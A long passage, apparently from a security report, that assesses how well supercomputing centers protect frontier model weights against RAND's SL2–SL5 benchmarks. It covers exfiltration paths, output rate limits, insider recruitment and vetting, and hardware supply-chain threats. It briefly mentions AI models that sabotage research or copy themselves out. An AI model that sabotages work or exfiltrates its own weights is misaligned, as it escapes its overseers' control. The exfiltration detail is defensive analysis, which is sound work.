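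The weights file can leave through the login node or the transfer node, both of which connect to outside networks. Compute nodes normally have private addresses that outsiders cannot reach, but some centers install a gateway so that machines on the private network can download software from the internet. Guo and colleagues warn that these gateways need extra caution. A program running beside the weights could use one to send data out.

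### Fast transfers and users' own code

Research groups routinely move many terabytes between instruments, laboratories and supercomputers, and a firewall that inspects all of this traffic can slow it badly. Guo and colleagues give this slowdown as the reason centers often use a design called the Science DMZ. It places the transfer nodes on a separate part of the network, close to the campus's outside connection, where a router filters traffic by simple rules such as which addresses may connect.

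The Science DMZ has some security advantages. A transfer node that runs only a few programs gives an intruder less to attack than a general-purpose server, and the center can restrict which remote sites may connect. But the network is designed to send very large files out quickly, and it would carry a stolen model as readily as the output of a climate simulation. The two are hard to distinguish by size alone, though traffic analysis may tell them apart.

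Users also routinely run their own code. Researchers regularly modify and recompile their programs to fix bugs or get more speed from an unusual machine, and they often understand that tuning better than the center's staff. They also share software between teams and build on open-source libraries. Guo and colleagues cite rminer, a data-mining application with 150 software dependencies. Scientific programmers do not routinely publish the security flaws in their code, and containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs, can hide software from a center's auditing tools.

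Any program that runs under a researcher's account can normally read whatever the researcher can read. A tampered library could therefore copy the weights while the researcher believed the job was only running an experiment. The moderate baseline includes a control, CM-7(5), that allows only listed programs to run. This control is hard to apply on a machine whose users compile new programs every day.

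### Firewalls, regulated-data enclaves and air gaps

SC-7, the moderate baseline's main boundary control, allows outside connections through managed interfaces. It also requires an organization to monitor communications at key points inside the system and put publicly accessible components on separate subnetworks. NIST's examples of managed interfaces, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, include routers and encrypted tunnels as well as firewalls, so a well-run Science DMZ could plausibly qualify.

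SC-7 does not limit how much an authorized user may send out. AC-4, also in the baseline, requires a system to enforce rules about where information may flow, but the organization writes those rules. SC-7(10) deals directly with data theft by requiring an organization to prevent exfiltration and test that it does, but it is in neither the moderate nor the high baseline. A FISMA-moderate system could therefore satisfy its boundary controls and still let a researcher send 2 terabytes to a collaborator abroad, if local policy allowed it.

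Some universities and national laboratories keep regulated data, such as health records or controlled unclassified information, in a separate enclave with its own accounts, storage and entry points. A center can build an enclave from dedicated machines or use software to partition a larger system. Guo and colleagues describe virtualized clusters in which a job spread over many nodes runs in its own isolated zone. Containers can also restrict a job to the files and network connections it needs. Guo and colleagues intend NIST's supercomputer overlay as a foundation that sites can customize for their own missions, so sites can add isolation measures like these.

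An enclave shuts out the center's other users and can close the open transfer path. This makes it more secure than the shared cluster, and it is probably the most a university could do without new hardware. But enclaves for regulated data are mainly meant to keep data away from unauthorized people. A medical researcher inside one is supposed to read the patient records, and usually does so with ordinary research code. Someone studying a frontier model needs to run it and perhaps examine its internal signals, but should never be able to copy the whole weight file, which an enclave that only controls who gets in does not prevent.

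A classified network goes further and has no connection to the internet, which is what people usually mean by an air gap. It can still extend over several buildings or cities. Thiergart and colleagues mention two protections used for the links between these locations. One is hardened or alarmed conduits for lines that carry national security information. The other is Type 1 encryptors, which the National Security Agency certifies and which are available to the government and its contractors.

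An air gap removes the direct route most remote intruders would use to enter and leave. Determined states have still crossed air gaps. RAND cites a review by the security firm ESET of 15 years of such attempts. It also cites press reports that a recruited insider helped the Stuxnet malware reach Iran's nuclear facilities. An air gap also does not change permissions inside the network. If a classified supercomputer has the same shared file system and login nodes as a university machine, a cleared user with access to the weights can copy them to another directory just as easily. Getting that copy out of the building is much harder, and how hard depends on guards, searches and controls on removable drives.

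### How isolation increases from SL2 to SL5

RAND's benchmarks tighten control first over copies of the weights, then over how people can use them, and finally over every outside connection.

| Level | Where the weights may be | How people reach them | Limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Servers only, encrypted; the same protections apply to every copy | From the internal network or a virtual private network, with hardware security keys | None |
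| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less-secure uses | Only through interfaces that make copying difficult | For users who run their own code, for example under 1% of the weights a year |
| SL4 | A physically separate setup | Through specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | Hardware limit across all network connections, for example 5% of the weights a year |
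| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights | In person and supervised, except for production-critical connections | For the isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month by any route |

Even SL2 is awkward for a shared supercomputer. RAND writes that the weights must not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system," which is roughly how research data are normally stored on a parallel file system. Researchers may make copies at SL2, but the organization must either block copies that lack the required protections or search for them regularly. At SL3, researchers cannot make extra copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each authorized duplicate.

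SL3 also ends direct read access, even for authorized users. RAND suggests three kinds of interface that could replace it:

- **Reviewed functions.** Users can call only functions that the security team considers hard to abuse. A public service would accept text and return text. Trusted researchers who retrain the model could send in vectors, get the final layer's output, and pass back the error signals that training needs.
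- **Metered output.** Users can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server limits how much can come out. One of the examples is 400 kilobytes an hour.
- **An isolated room.** Users work freely on a computer with no network connection or working ports, and security staff make sure that nobody carries electronic devices in or out.

It is hard to design reviewed functions that don't leak the weights. If a function returns a single weight, a user could call it billions of times and rebuild the file. An engineer could also extract the weights by running the model with a custom loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors). RAND would limit metered access to 100 people, access to the isolated room to 50 and the ability to copy weights to 20.

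Interpretability work constantly needs new code, so metered output and the isolated room matter most for a site devoted to outside research. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular interpretability and debugging software, satisfy none of the three options because they give full access to the weights. A university enclave that let researchers load a model into their usual tools would therefore miss the SL3 benchmark, regardless of its firewall.

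At SL4, the weights move into a protected device or data center with only a few defined connections. Output limits now apply to every network connection and are enforced by hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth. The site also removes wireless modules, speakers and other unneeded means of communication. Any program on a machine with access to the weights must pass a security review, and RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have many dependencies. A research site would have to secure these platforms at great effort or write its own.

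Under SL5, weights can be stored in two ways. The first is on a completely isolated network. Data rarely leave it, and only after several people have approved the transfer, on media that can hold at most 1 percent of the full weights (20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte file). The second is in a sealed device that runs and fine-tunes the model but has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and it expected research that needs direct access to the weights to take place on the isolated network. Interpretability research is therefore possible under SL5 in principle, but researchers have to travel to the site where the model is stored.

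### The weight enclave in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues try to keep more of the research online by putting one isolated area inside another. The outer area, the SL5 network, has no external connections but can link several secure facilities. Inside it are weight enclaves, smaller networks that hold the protected models and any systems that need direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and interpretability research take place in an enclave, while other work takes place in the outer network.

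Code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave. The draft prohibits interactive coding there, so researchers could not use notebooks or command lines to run an instruction, look at the result and decide what to try next. Much interpretability research is done this way. Under the draft, a researcher could develop a method on a less sensitive model in the outer network, then submit the finished program to run on the protected model. Following up surprising results would be slow because each change to the program would have to be tested and signed again.

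Allowing only signed programs to run adds protection that network limits alone do not provide. An attacker who can run arbitrary code with access to the weights can compress them, split them up or hide them in innocent-looking results, while an attacker restricted to signed programs has to find a flaw in one of those programs or a harmful way to combine several.

The draft's hardware limit on outbound data applies at the edge of each enclave. To fit legitimate work within the limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a site could place systems that need large amounts of data inside the enclave, summarize results before sending them out, or strip the intermediate reasoning from a model's answers. Each enclave must stay within one facility and cannot have a direct network link to another enclave. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train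 one model across several sites.

The draft sets no figure for the limit. The right limit depends on the size of the model and how long the site wants to delay a thief, and Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question. They also doubt whether anyone can secure the long-distance links between facilities against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in a row. A research site in one building would avoid that problem.

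### How long a theft would take

The effect of a limit follows from the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A 2-terabyte file, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, takes 160 seconds to transfer at 100 gigabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

These figures assume that the thief has uninterrupted use of the connection's full speed and no other way to get the data out. They also assume that the thief needs all 2 terabytes, which may be wrong. RAND notes that models still work decently when each weight is cut to 4 bits. If the original used 16 bits per weight, the thief would need only 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts," and a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises sites to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual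 size, or 200 gigabytes in this example.

| Limit on output | Full file (2 TB) | 4-bit version (500 GB) | One tenth (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 40 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 19 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5 example) | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months |
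| 5% of the full file a year (SL4 example) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the full file a year (SL3 example) | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |

At 1 megabit a second, 3.9 terabytes could leave in a year, nearly two complete copies of the weights. The SL4 example of 5% a year comes to about 25 kilobits a second for this file, roughly a fortieth of that speed. An OC4 operation can last a year, long enough to take the whole file at 1 megabit a second. At the SL4 rate, it would get 100 gigabytes, half of the smallest useful version in the table. An OC5 operation can last for years and might get all of that version. A site that followed the advice to use the smaller size would allow only 5% of 200 gigabytes a year, and the theft would again take 20 years.

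The SL4 and SL5 examples limit different kinds of transfer. The SL4 limit is for connections that run continuously. The SL5 example allows more data out, 50 gigabytes a month or 600 gigabytes a year, but several people have to approve whatever leaves the isolated network. SL5 also includes the SL4 measures, so the lower SL4 rate would still apply to any continuous connection.

RAND's examples for SL3 are hard to combine. It suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each approved researcher and a maximum of about 50 accounts. Together, these accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the 2-terabyte file, far above the suggested total of 1%. A site that used personal quotas would also need a limit on the total, in case an attacker took over many accounts.

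### The dispute over output limits

All of this depends on the weights being much larger than the output that people legitimately need, which is true for text. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits a second, so the SL4 rate of 25 kilobits a second could supply about 250 people reading continuously.

Interpretability research can produce far more data. In an illustrative model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), a complete record of the internal signals would take up 2 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a 1,000-token text. The SL4 limit would allow a site to export about 50 of these 2-gigabyte records a year, and the SL5 limit about 25 a month. Researchers would have to analyze the signals where the model runs and export only their findings. This is possible for many experiments, but hard to combine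 with a ban on interactive coding.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits work and how much they would hinder legitimate use. Supporters expected no significant effect on legitimate use, while critics expected severe harm. The two groups may partly have had different users in mind, since a limit that would barely affect a text service could stop an interpretability laboratory from exporting its data.

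The disagreement about how well output limits work is harder to settle. A limit leaves other routes open, such as stealing a drive, and it gets weaker as capable models shrink. At 1 megabit a second, a 20-gigabyte model could be copied out in less than two days, and RAND accepts that the approach may become untenable if models of that kind become dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues likewise write that a site will need other controls if the weights are not substantially larger than the required output. Output limits are still well suited to very large models, which take much longer to copy. Most other network defenses work only if staff configure them correctly or notice an intruder, whereas a slow cable delays a thief even if they do neither.

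A university center could adopt a limit of 25 kilobits a second only for a separate enclave, because applying it to the whole machine would end the center's normal work. The enclave would need its own storage and its own exits, with no route through the shared file system to the fast transfer nodes.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

Los Alamos had OpenAI's o3 running on a classified network by August 2025, so at least one frontier developer has accepted such a network for its weights. Keating's account mentions locked briefcases, which suggests that the weights arrived on physical media. Physical delivery would fit the network's isolation, since an online transfer would have needed an outside connection. It also resembles the SL5 draft's rule for moving weights between enclaves, although the draft came out later and its rule includes encryption, which the reported details do not mention.

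Venado is much better isolated from the internet than a university center or a typical FISMA-moderate system. How it compares with stricter levels of isolation is less clear, because a classified network can connect several sites and researchers at Livermore and Sandia were also to use the model. If they reach it from their own buildings, the setup is closer to the SL5 draft's outer network than to an isolated room. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows outside connections only for production-critical uses and calls for all other work to be done in person.

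It is also unclear from the published facts whether users can only send questions to o3 or can run their own code where the weights are stored. If they can only send questions, Venado could meet the SL3 requirement for a restricted interface fairly easily, because scientists who use a model as a tool do not need to read its weights. A neutral site for interpretability research could copy the classified network and the guarded delivery from Los Alamos, but it would still have to build a metered or isolated way for outsiders to work on the model's internals.

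## Insider controls

Isolating a network does little to protect weights from the people who run its machines. A storage administrator on an air-gapped supercomputer can still open the weight file, because the job requires control of the storage servers. An insider is anyone whose job or account already gets them past some of the site's defenses. At a computing center, that includes system administrators, engineers from the companies that supply and repair the hardware, facility staff such as electricians, and every researcher with an account. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out as insiders, although version 0.1 of their SL5 draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

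Loyal employees can also pose an insider risk. According to RAND, mistakes and careless habits account for a large portion of insider risk. Outsiders can also impersonate insiders. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began when an attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. A background check doesn't stop this kind of attack. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action can help, because the intruder then needs a second person's account.

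Foreign intelligence services also recruit insiders, and RAND considers this easier and less risky than most people assume. Recruiters can conceal whom they work for and choose a story that suits the target. They might pose as transparency campaigners to an employee who finds the organization too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI progress to one who wants that. The approach often begins with an attractive business or academic proposal. A neutral site for outside research would probably attract many people who hold such views. Its staff would also receive genuine academic proposals all the time, so a false one would be hard to spot.

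Coercion can begin with a small request. A recruiter might persuade someone to copy one file, saying it is a minor matter, and later threaten to report the theft unless the person keeps helping. States can also threaten a target's friends and family.

### Why insiders separate SL2 from SL3

The experts' feasibility scores help explain why RAND doesn't address insiders until SL3. Each score represents a range of probabilities that one attacker of a given class would succeed against one arbitrary target.

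| Method | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Training an agent who then gets a job at the target | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Gaining financial or legal leverage over the organization | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
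| Getting access with the leaders' knowledge, often covertly | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Bribery and extortion go from the lowest score at OC2 to the second highest at OC3. The scores are rough averages of expert estimates that varied widely, but the increase is large enough that considerable error would not erase it. A site without insider controls could reach SL2 but not SL3, however well it isolated its network.

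At OC4, attackers become fairly good at placing agents, so a site has to worry about new hires as well as existing staff. An agent does not need special training for each target, because many organizations look for similar candidates. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological institute, who passed information about weapons research to the Soviet Union. RAND also mentions that grants can be used to gain leverage over an organization. A university has no investors to vet, but its donors and research partners could apply similar pressure.

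### From background checks to supervised access

Some of the insider measures in RAND's benchmarks make it less likely that a person will turn against the site, and others limit what one person can do alone.

| Level | Measures aimed at the person | Limits on acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Security training; no insider threat program | Access only for relevant staff, including the whole development team; frequent removal of unneeded permissions |
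| SL3 | Insider threat program, with background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; security staff review sensitive actions beforehand; permissions expire |
| SL4 | Program with two tiers; occasional integrity tests | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving changes to the weight interface; no access for third parties |
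| SL5 | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material | Nobody interacts with the system without other trusted, authorized people; no way to recover lost keys |

An insider threat program combines information from different offices, such as computer logs and personnel records, and makes one team responsible for acting on it. The NIST catalog, whose text Thiergart and colleagues reprint, cites compelling evidence that some types of insider crime often follow conflicts with coworkers or a pattern of disgruntled behavior. It also warns that using personnel records this way could raise significant privacy concerns, and says that a legal team should take part.

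RAND's proposed controls rely partly on coworkers to report what they see. RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking sensitive material, in which people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. This is a good reason to make reporting easy. However, the study does not report that anyone noticed such behavior in the other 60% or so, and in some cases people may have noticed only after the material was taken. The study also excludes thieves who were never caught.

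Multiparty authorization, which requires at least two people to approve an action, works even when an insider's behavior looks normal, but only if nobody can bypass it. RAND warns about systems that let a user force a change through, and about files that someone can edit directly, outside the normal approval tool. An administrator of an ordinary research cluster can usually do both.

Even a strict approval rule can fail if an attacker takes over two employees' devices and uses one to approve what the other proposes, perhaps at night. The 24-hour delay at SL4 is meant to give other people time to notice the change and block it.

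RAND's two tiers at SL4 separate general staff from those with direct access to the weights. The lower tier should match the National Insider Threat Policy, which applies to federal bodies that handle classified information. The higher tier should resemble the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This tier would involve some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND considers it unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, but writes that at least some kinds have deterred it.

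SL5 bans key recovery, so a lost key makes the data permanently unreadable. This prevents an attacker who cannot steal a key from persuading or bribing support staff to issue a new one. Physical protection for staff guards against extortion, which screening cannot rule out because even a loyal employee can be threatened into stealing.

### Personnel rules at the three kinds of site

The rules for each kind of site cover only some of these measures. The university column in the table describes a center that must follow SP 800-171 for at least one system. A center that holds no regulated data may have no externally imposed personnel rules for its computers.

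| | University HPC center under SP 800-171 | FISMA-moderate system | Classified facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Before access to the protected information | Before access, to a depth that depends on the post (PS-2, PS-3) | Clearance, plus a need for the information |
| Rescreening | No interval | Conditions and intervals that the agency sets | Continuous vetting |
| Separation of duties | Required | Required (AC-5) | Required, with need-to-know limits as well |
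| Two-person control | Not required | Not required | Depends on the site and the material |
| Removal of access | When people leave or change jobs | Within a period that the agency sets (PS-4) | Also when someone loses a clearance |
| Insider threat program | Awareness training only | Only if the organization also handles classified information | Mandatory |

The edition of SP 800-171 that defense contracts use has only two requirements under personnel security. The center must screen people before they get access, and it must protect its systems when those people leave or move to another post. The standard does not define how thorough the screening must be. Outside the regulated system, the center can apply its own policy, and a research group's leader often vouches for a new account.

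Universities have particular trouble removing access when people leave. Human resources knows when an employee leaves and can tell the computing center to close the account, but the university may not know when an outside collaborator leaves a university in another country. Expiring permissions, as in RAND's SL3, solve this by closing the account unless someone renews it, though they do not retrieve any copy of the weights that the collaborator made earlier.

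On a FISMA-moderate system, the agency assigns each position a risk designation under PS-2, which determines how deep the investigation goes. PS-3 requires screening before anyone gets access and lets the agency decide when to repeat it. PS-6 adds signed agreements, such as nondisclosure terms and rules of behavior. An administrator whose misconduct could harm government operations would probably be in a public trust position. For such positions, according to a separate RAND report on federal vetting, the hiring agency decides eligibility as part of its wider judgment of the person's suitability or fitness.

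The head of the Office of Personnel Management is responsible for suitability and the Director of National Intelligence for security clearances, according to the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The orders behind the standards include one from 2009 on reinvestigating people in positions of public trust, so repeat checks are not limited to staff with clearances.

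A moderate system is therefore ahead of most university machines in screening, but its baseline alone does not meet SL3. None of NIST's three baselines includes dual authorization, NIST's term for two-person control. An agency can add it. An agency that does classified work elsewhere must also already have an insider threat program, which it could extend to the moderate system. Unless the agency does both, weak insider controls limit the system to about SL2.

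Classified facilities have much stronger rules about people. According to RAND's vetting report, applicants can get a clearance only if they need classified information for their official duties and a US agency sponsors them. Federal regulations also divide national security positions into three levels based on the damage the holder could do (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*). After granting a clearance, the government continues to check records on the holder, a practice called continuous vetting. Department of the Air Force guidance covers continuous vetting, reinvestigations and the reporting of foreign travel.

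The insider threat programs at these sites must also have a senior official in charge, monitor what individual employees do on government-owned classified computers, train staff, draw on information from other offices and assess themselves. These requirements come from the same national policy that RAND uses for the lower tier at SL4, so a classified facility already meets that tier on paper.

The higher tier is less certain. A clearance does not automatically put a supercomputer administrator in a reliability program, and does not stop them from acting alone. A classified site that relied on clearances and gave one person full control of its storage would miss the SL3 measure on multiparty authorization, despite having better screening than SL3 requires. The clearances of the people around OpenAI's model on Venado are a good sign, but it would be more useful to know how many of them can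 read the file without a second person's approval.

### Spies who held clearances

Several of RAND's examples of successful recruitment involve workforces with security clearances. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her because she opposed US policy toward Central America. RAND quotes the FBI in describing Robert Hanssen's case as the bureau's most damaging. Hanssen said he spied purely for money, though people who knew him suggested other motives. In 2023, authorities arrested two Navy sailors for passing sensitive military information to China in exchange for bribes.

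These cases show why no single check is enough. A financial review might have raised questions about a spy who wanted money but would have revealed little about one with political motives. People's beliefs and circumstances can also change after they receive a clearance, which is the main reason for vetting them continuously.

The famous spy cases show that a clearance does not prove a person is safe to leave alone with the weights. They do not show that clearances are useless, or how often they fail, because the public hears about spies who got through and were later caught, but rarely about applicants whom investigators turned away or people who never applied because they expected to fail.

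### Sensitivity levels in the SL5 draft

Private companies and universities cannot grant clearances, and the sponsorship rule makes clearances hard to get for people outside government. Valuable model weights are not automatically classified, so a university that held a company's weights without a classified contract would have no classified work to justify an application.

Thiergart and colleagues try to build a private substitute that assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and to the infrastructure critical to their security. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights. The organization reviews these designations every year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly.

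| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | Nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Also reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, with verified interviews of the person and references | Also dual authorization and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same, with interviews | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the job |

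The private SF-86 is the draft's version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and it uses only sources that a private organization may lawfully consult. Monitoring increases with the security level, from periodic criminal record checks and account audits to close observation of custodians on the most restricted systems. If warning signs appear, the organization can suspend a person's access.

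Rescreening takes place every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also after a promotion to a higher level or a warning from monitoring. For custodians of the weights, 13 months is longer than the six-month interval in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which also applies at SL5. Continuous monitoring may make up for some of the difference, but Thiergart and colleagues don't explain why they chose 13 months. A later version could easily change the interval.

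At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. The draft suggests that software should enforce the rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. Two authorized people must also be present in the secured area at all times. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the people who share these duties, because two colleagues who always work together have more opportunity to collude. It also notes that dual authorization carries a risk in emergencies that call for an immediate response. A research site can usually leave a model offline until a second person arrives.

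Thiergart and colleagues call the framework the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances but doubt it is strong enough. Private investigators cannot search the government's intelligence files, which may contain the evidence against a trained foreign agent. The draft therefore raises classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal authority as ways to involve the government. Nevo likewise lists personnel security as one of five needs in a proposed national program to reach SL5.

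Some of the remaining problems would be worse at a university. Many research groups depend on people who are not US citizens, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen them to an equivalent standard. They also question whether the monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. Reporting foreign contacts would be a constant task for scientists with collaborators abroad, and limits on second jobs would conflict with the consulting that many professors do.

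A site that collects private SF-86 questionnaires would need to protect them almost as carefully as the weights, because it would hold a list of its custodians together with material that could help someone bribe or extort them. RAND mentions the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential. The breach affected tens of millions of SF-86 records.

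### How many people can read the file

Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people. The number of people with access at a shared center is easy to underestimate, because most of those who can read a private file are not on its list of permitted users. The next table shows how many people could read one research group's weights on the main file system of an imaginary mid-sized center, using assumed staffing figures.

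| Role | Route to the weights | People |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of computing nodes and the scheduler | Full rights on machines connected to the file system | 5 |
| Storage and archive administrators | Control of the servers and older copies | 3 |
| Network and account administrators | Power to reset a researcher's login or join the group | 2 |
| Security staff | Full rights for investigations | 2 |
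| User support staff | Extra rights to repair failed jobs | 3 |
| Vendor engineers | Remote or on-site repair of storage and nodes | 4 |
| Members of the research group | Ordinary permission to read the file | 8 |
| **Total** | | **27** |

The total excludes facility staff, on the assumption that the drives are encrypted and a stolen one would be unreadable. It also excludes other account holders, perhaps hundreds of people, any of whom might gain administrator access by exploiting an unpatched flaw.

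Twenty-seven is arguably in the low tens, so a university center might meet the strictest experts' limit on numbers more easily than an AI company whose whole research staff works with the model. But all 27 people could copy the file, and RAND's SL3 benchmark allows only 20 to make copies. Removing access for the four vendor engineers and three support staff would bring the total to 20. Those 20 could still each copy the weights alone, and probably nobody would have screened them for this purpose.

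A simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose that each person has the same small chance p, in a given year, of becoming a thief, giving in to threats or losing control of an account, and that these events are independent. If any one of n people can take the weights, the chance that at least one is in a position to do so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every copy needs two people, at least two must be compromised, and the chance falls to:

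1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p set at 0.5%, purely for illustration, the results are as follows.

| People with access | One person can act alone | Two people must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0% | 0.04% |
| 27 | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.0% |

In this model, 27 people under two-person control are safer than six who can act alone. Reducing the number of people still helps, especially when the site also requires two-person control. With 100 people, two-person control leaves a 9% risk each year, which supports the experts who wanted a small group.

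The assumption of independence makes the right-hand column too optimistic. An intelligence service that has recruited one administrator will look for a second, and malware on one administrator's computer may spread to another's. Better screening would lower p in both columns, but nobody can currently estimate by how much.

Other experts opposed such a deep cut. RAND answers that restricted software interfaces greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Researchers who can use a model but cannot copy it pose less danger than the same number who can read the file. In the example, such an interface would remove the eight members of the research group from the count.

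This argument works for researchers but not for the people who operate the system. An administrator with full rights can go around the interface or change its code, so the 19 staff and vendor engineers in the example could still copy the weights. To reduce that number, the center would have to move the weights to a separate enclave, give it a dedicated team of perhaps six, and shut out vendors and general support staff. With two-person control over the enclave's administrator rights, the center could let in many more researchers without increasing the number of people who can copy the weights.

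## Hardware supply chain and trust in the accelerators

A computing center can shut out vendor engineers and require two people for every copy of the weights, but it still depends on the companies that designed, built and delivered its machines. A supply chain attack goes through one of these companies. In a case that RAND cites, US and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. This exposed the secrets of dozens of countries over several decades. The customers' guards and clearances could not have helped, because the machines were already flawed when they arrived.

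### From chip design to disposal

AI models run mostly on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic that models need. NVIDIA, the leading supplier, designs its accelerators but relies on other firms to manufacture them. Others mount the chips on boards. An integrator then combines the boards with storage and network equipment, delivers the finished supercomputer and often maintains it for years. A state could interfere at any of these stages.

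| Stage | What a state could do | Control in the NIST catalog | In the moderate baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Add a hidden function or weaken a security feature | Design documents from the developer (SA-17) | No |
| Chip manufacture | Make a chip that differs from its design | Tamper protection throughout the life cycle (SR-9(1)) | No |
| Board assembly | Add a component or substitute a counterfeit | Authenticity checks (SR-11) | Yes |
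| Integration | Install altered firmware or leave a hidden account | Supplier reviews (SR-6), assessment before acceptance (SR-5(2)) | SR-6 only |
| Delivery | Open a shipment and swap a part | Inspection for tampering (SR-10) | Yes |
| Firmware updates | Send a malicious update | Protection of startup firmware (SI-7(10)), code authentication (SI-7(15)) | No |
| Maintenance | Take over an engineer's remote session or supply an altered spare part | Rules for remote maintenance (MA-4) and maintenance staff (MA-5) | Yes |
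| Disposal | Recover weights or keys from a discarded drive | Erasure of media (MP-6), component disposal (SR-12) | Yes |

The moderate baseline does little to prevent tampering while a chip is being designed and made. Such tampering is also the hardest to find, because a buyer normally has no trusted copy of the chip for comparison.

There is little public evidence of altered hardware. RAND's example of Chinese tampering with server hardware is an allegation, whereas many of its cases of compromised software and stolen credentials are well documented. States may rarely need to alter hardware, or they may be good at hiding it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

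Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a component, is easier to change than a chip. Thiergart and colleagues say protecting it is essential because firmware implements an accelerator's other defenses, so an attacker who can modify it can turn them off. Their SL5 draft therefore requires accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if the attacker fully controls the host computer. This works only while the manufacturer's signing key stays secret. RAND reports that attackers have used code-signing keys stolen from Microsoft in hundreds of malicious programs.

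Updates fix known flaws, but they can also let in attackers who have compromised the supplier. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives an organization about seven days to install critical updates on production systems, including firmware, because known flaws are easy to exploit. In the SolarWinds attack, however, intruders went through one software company to reach Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and many US government departments. A site with an isolated network has to carry its updates in by hand, which gives staff time to test them but leaves known flaws open for longer.

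Maintenance access can expose a site through a company it has never dealt with. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other organizations, through one of Okta's outside vendors, and could then reach 366 companies. A supercomputer vendor with a permanent remote connection to its customers' machines would be a similar target. MA-4 requires an organization to approve and monitor remote maintenance sessions, use strong authentication and close the connection afterward.

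Computing centers dispose of drives long before a machine retires, because drives in large storage systems fail regularly. A center that returns a failed drive under warranty may be handing over part of the weights. The risk is much smaller if the drive is encrypted and the center keeps the key.

### Hardware requirements from SL3 to SL5

RAND's SL3 benchmark mostly concerns the choice of supplier. The benchmark calls for an organization to buy its servers, staff devices and peripherals from companies that it has reviewed and found relatively secure, and to avoid those facing allegations of espionage. Any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the organization itself. For a research center, that would include an integrator with remote access. RAND extends the concern to air conditioning because thieves stole customer data from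 the retailer Target after getting in through its heating and cooling contractor.

At SL4, a supplier's reputation is no longer enough, and all hardware must pass a source-code audit. RAND calls network cards and graphics processors, two of the main components of an AI supercomputer, "currently a particularly large gap." SL4 also requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for documenting how a supplier built a program. SLSA does not detect malicious code that the supplier put into the source, and it does not cover a program's dependencies, so a site has to check each dependency separately. SL4 also adds confidential computing "when available."

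SL5 calls for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, for the components most critical to the weights' security. The proof covers only the design, so a site would still need to establish that the factory built the same thing. SL5 also requires an organization to develop its own hardware or buy products that a highly reliable and well-informed source has vetted, such as those on a short list from the national security community.

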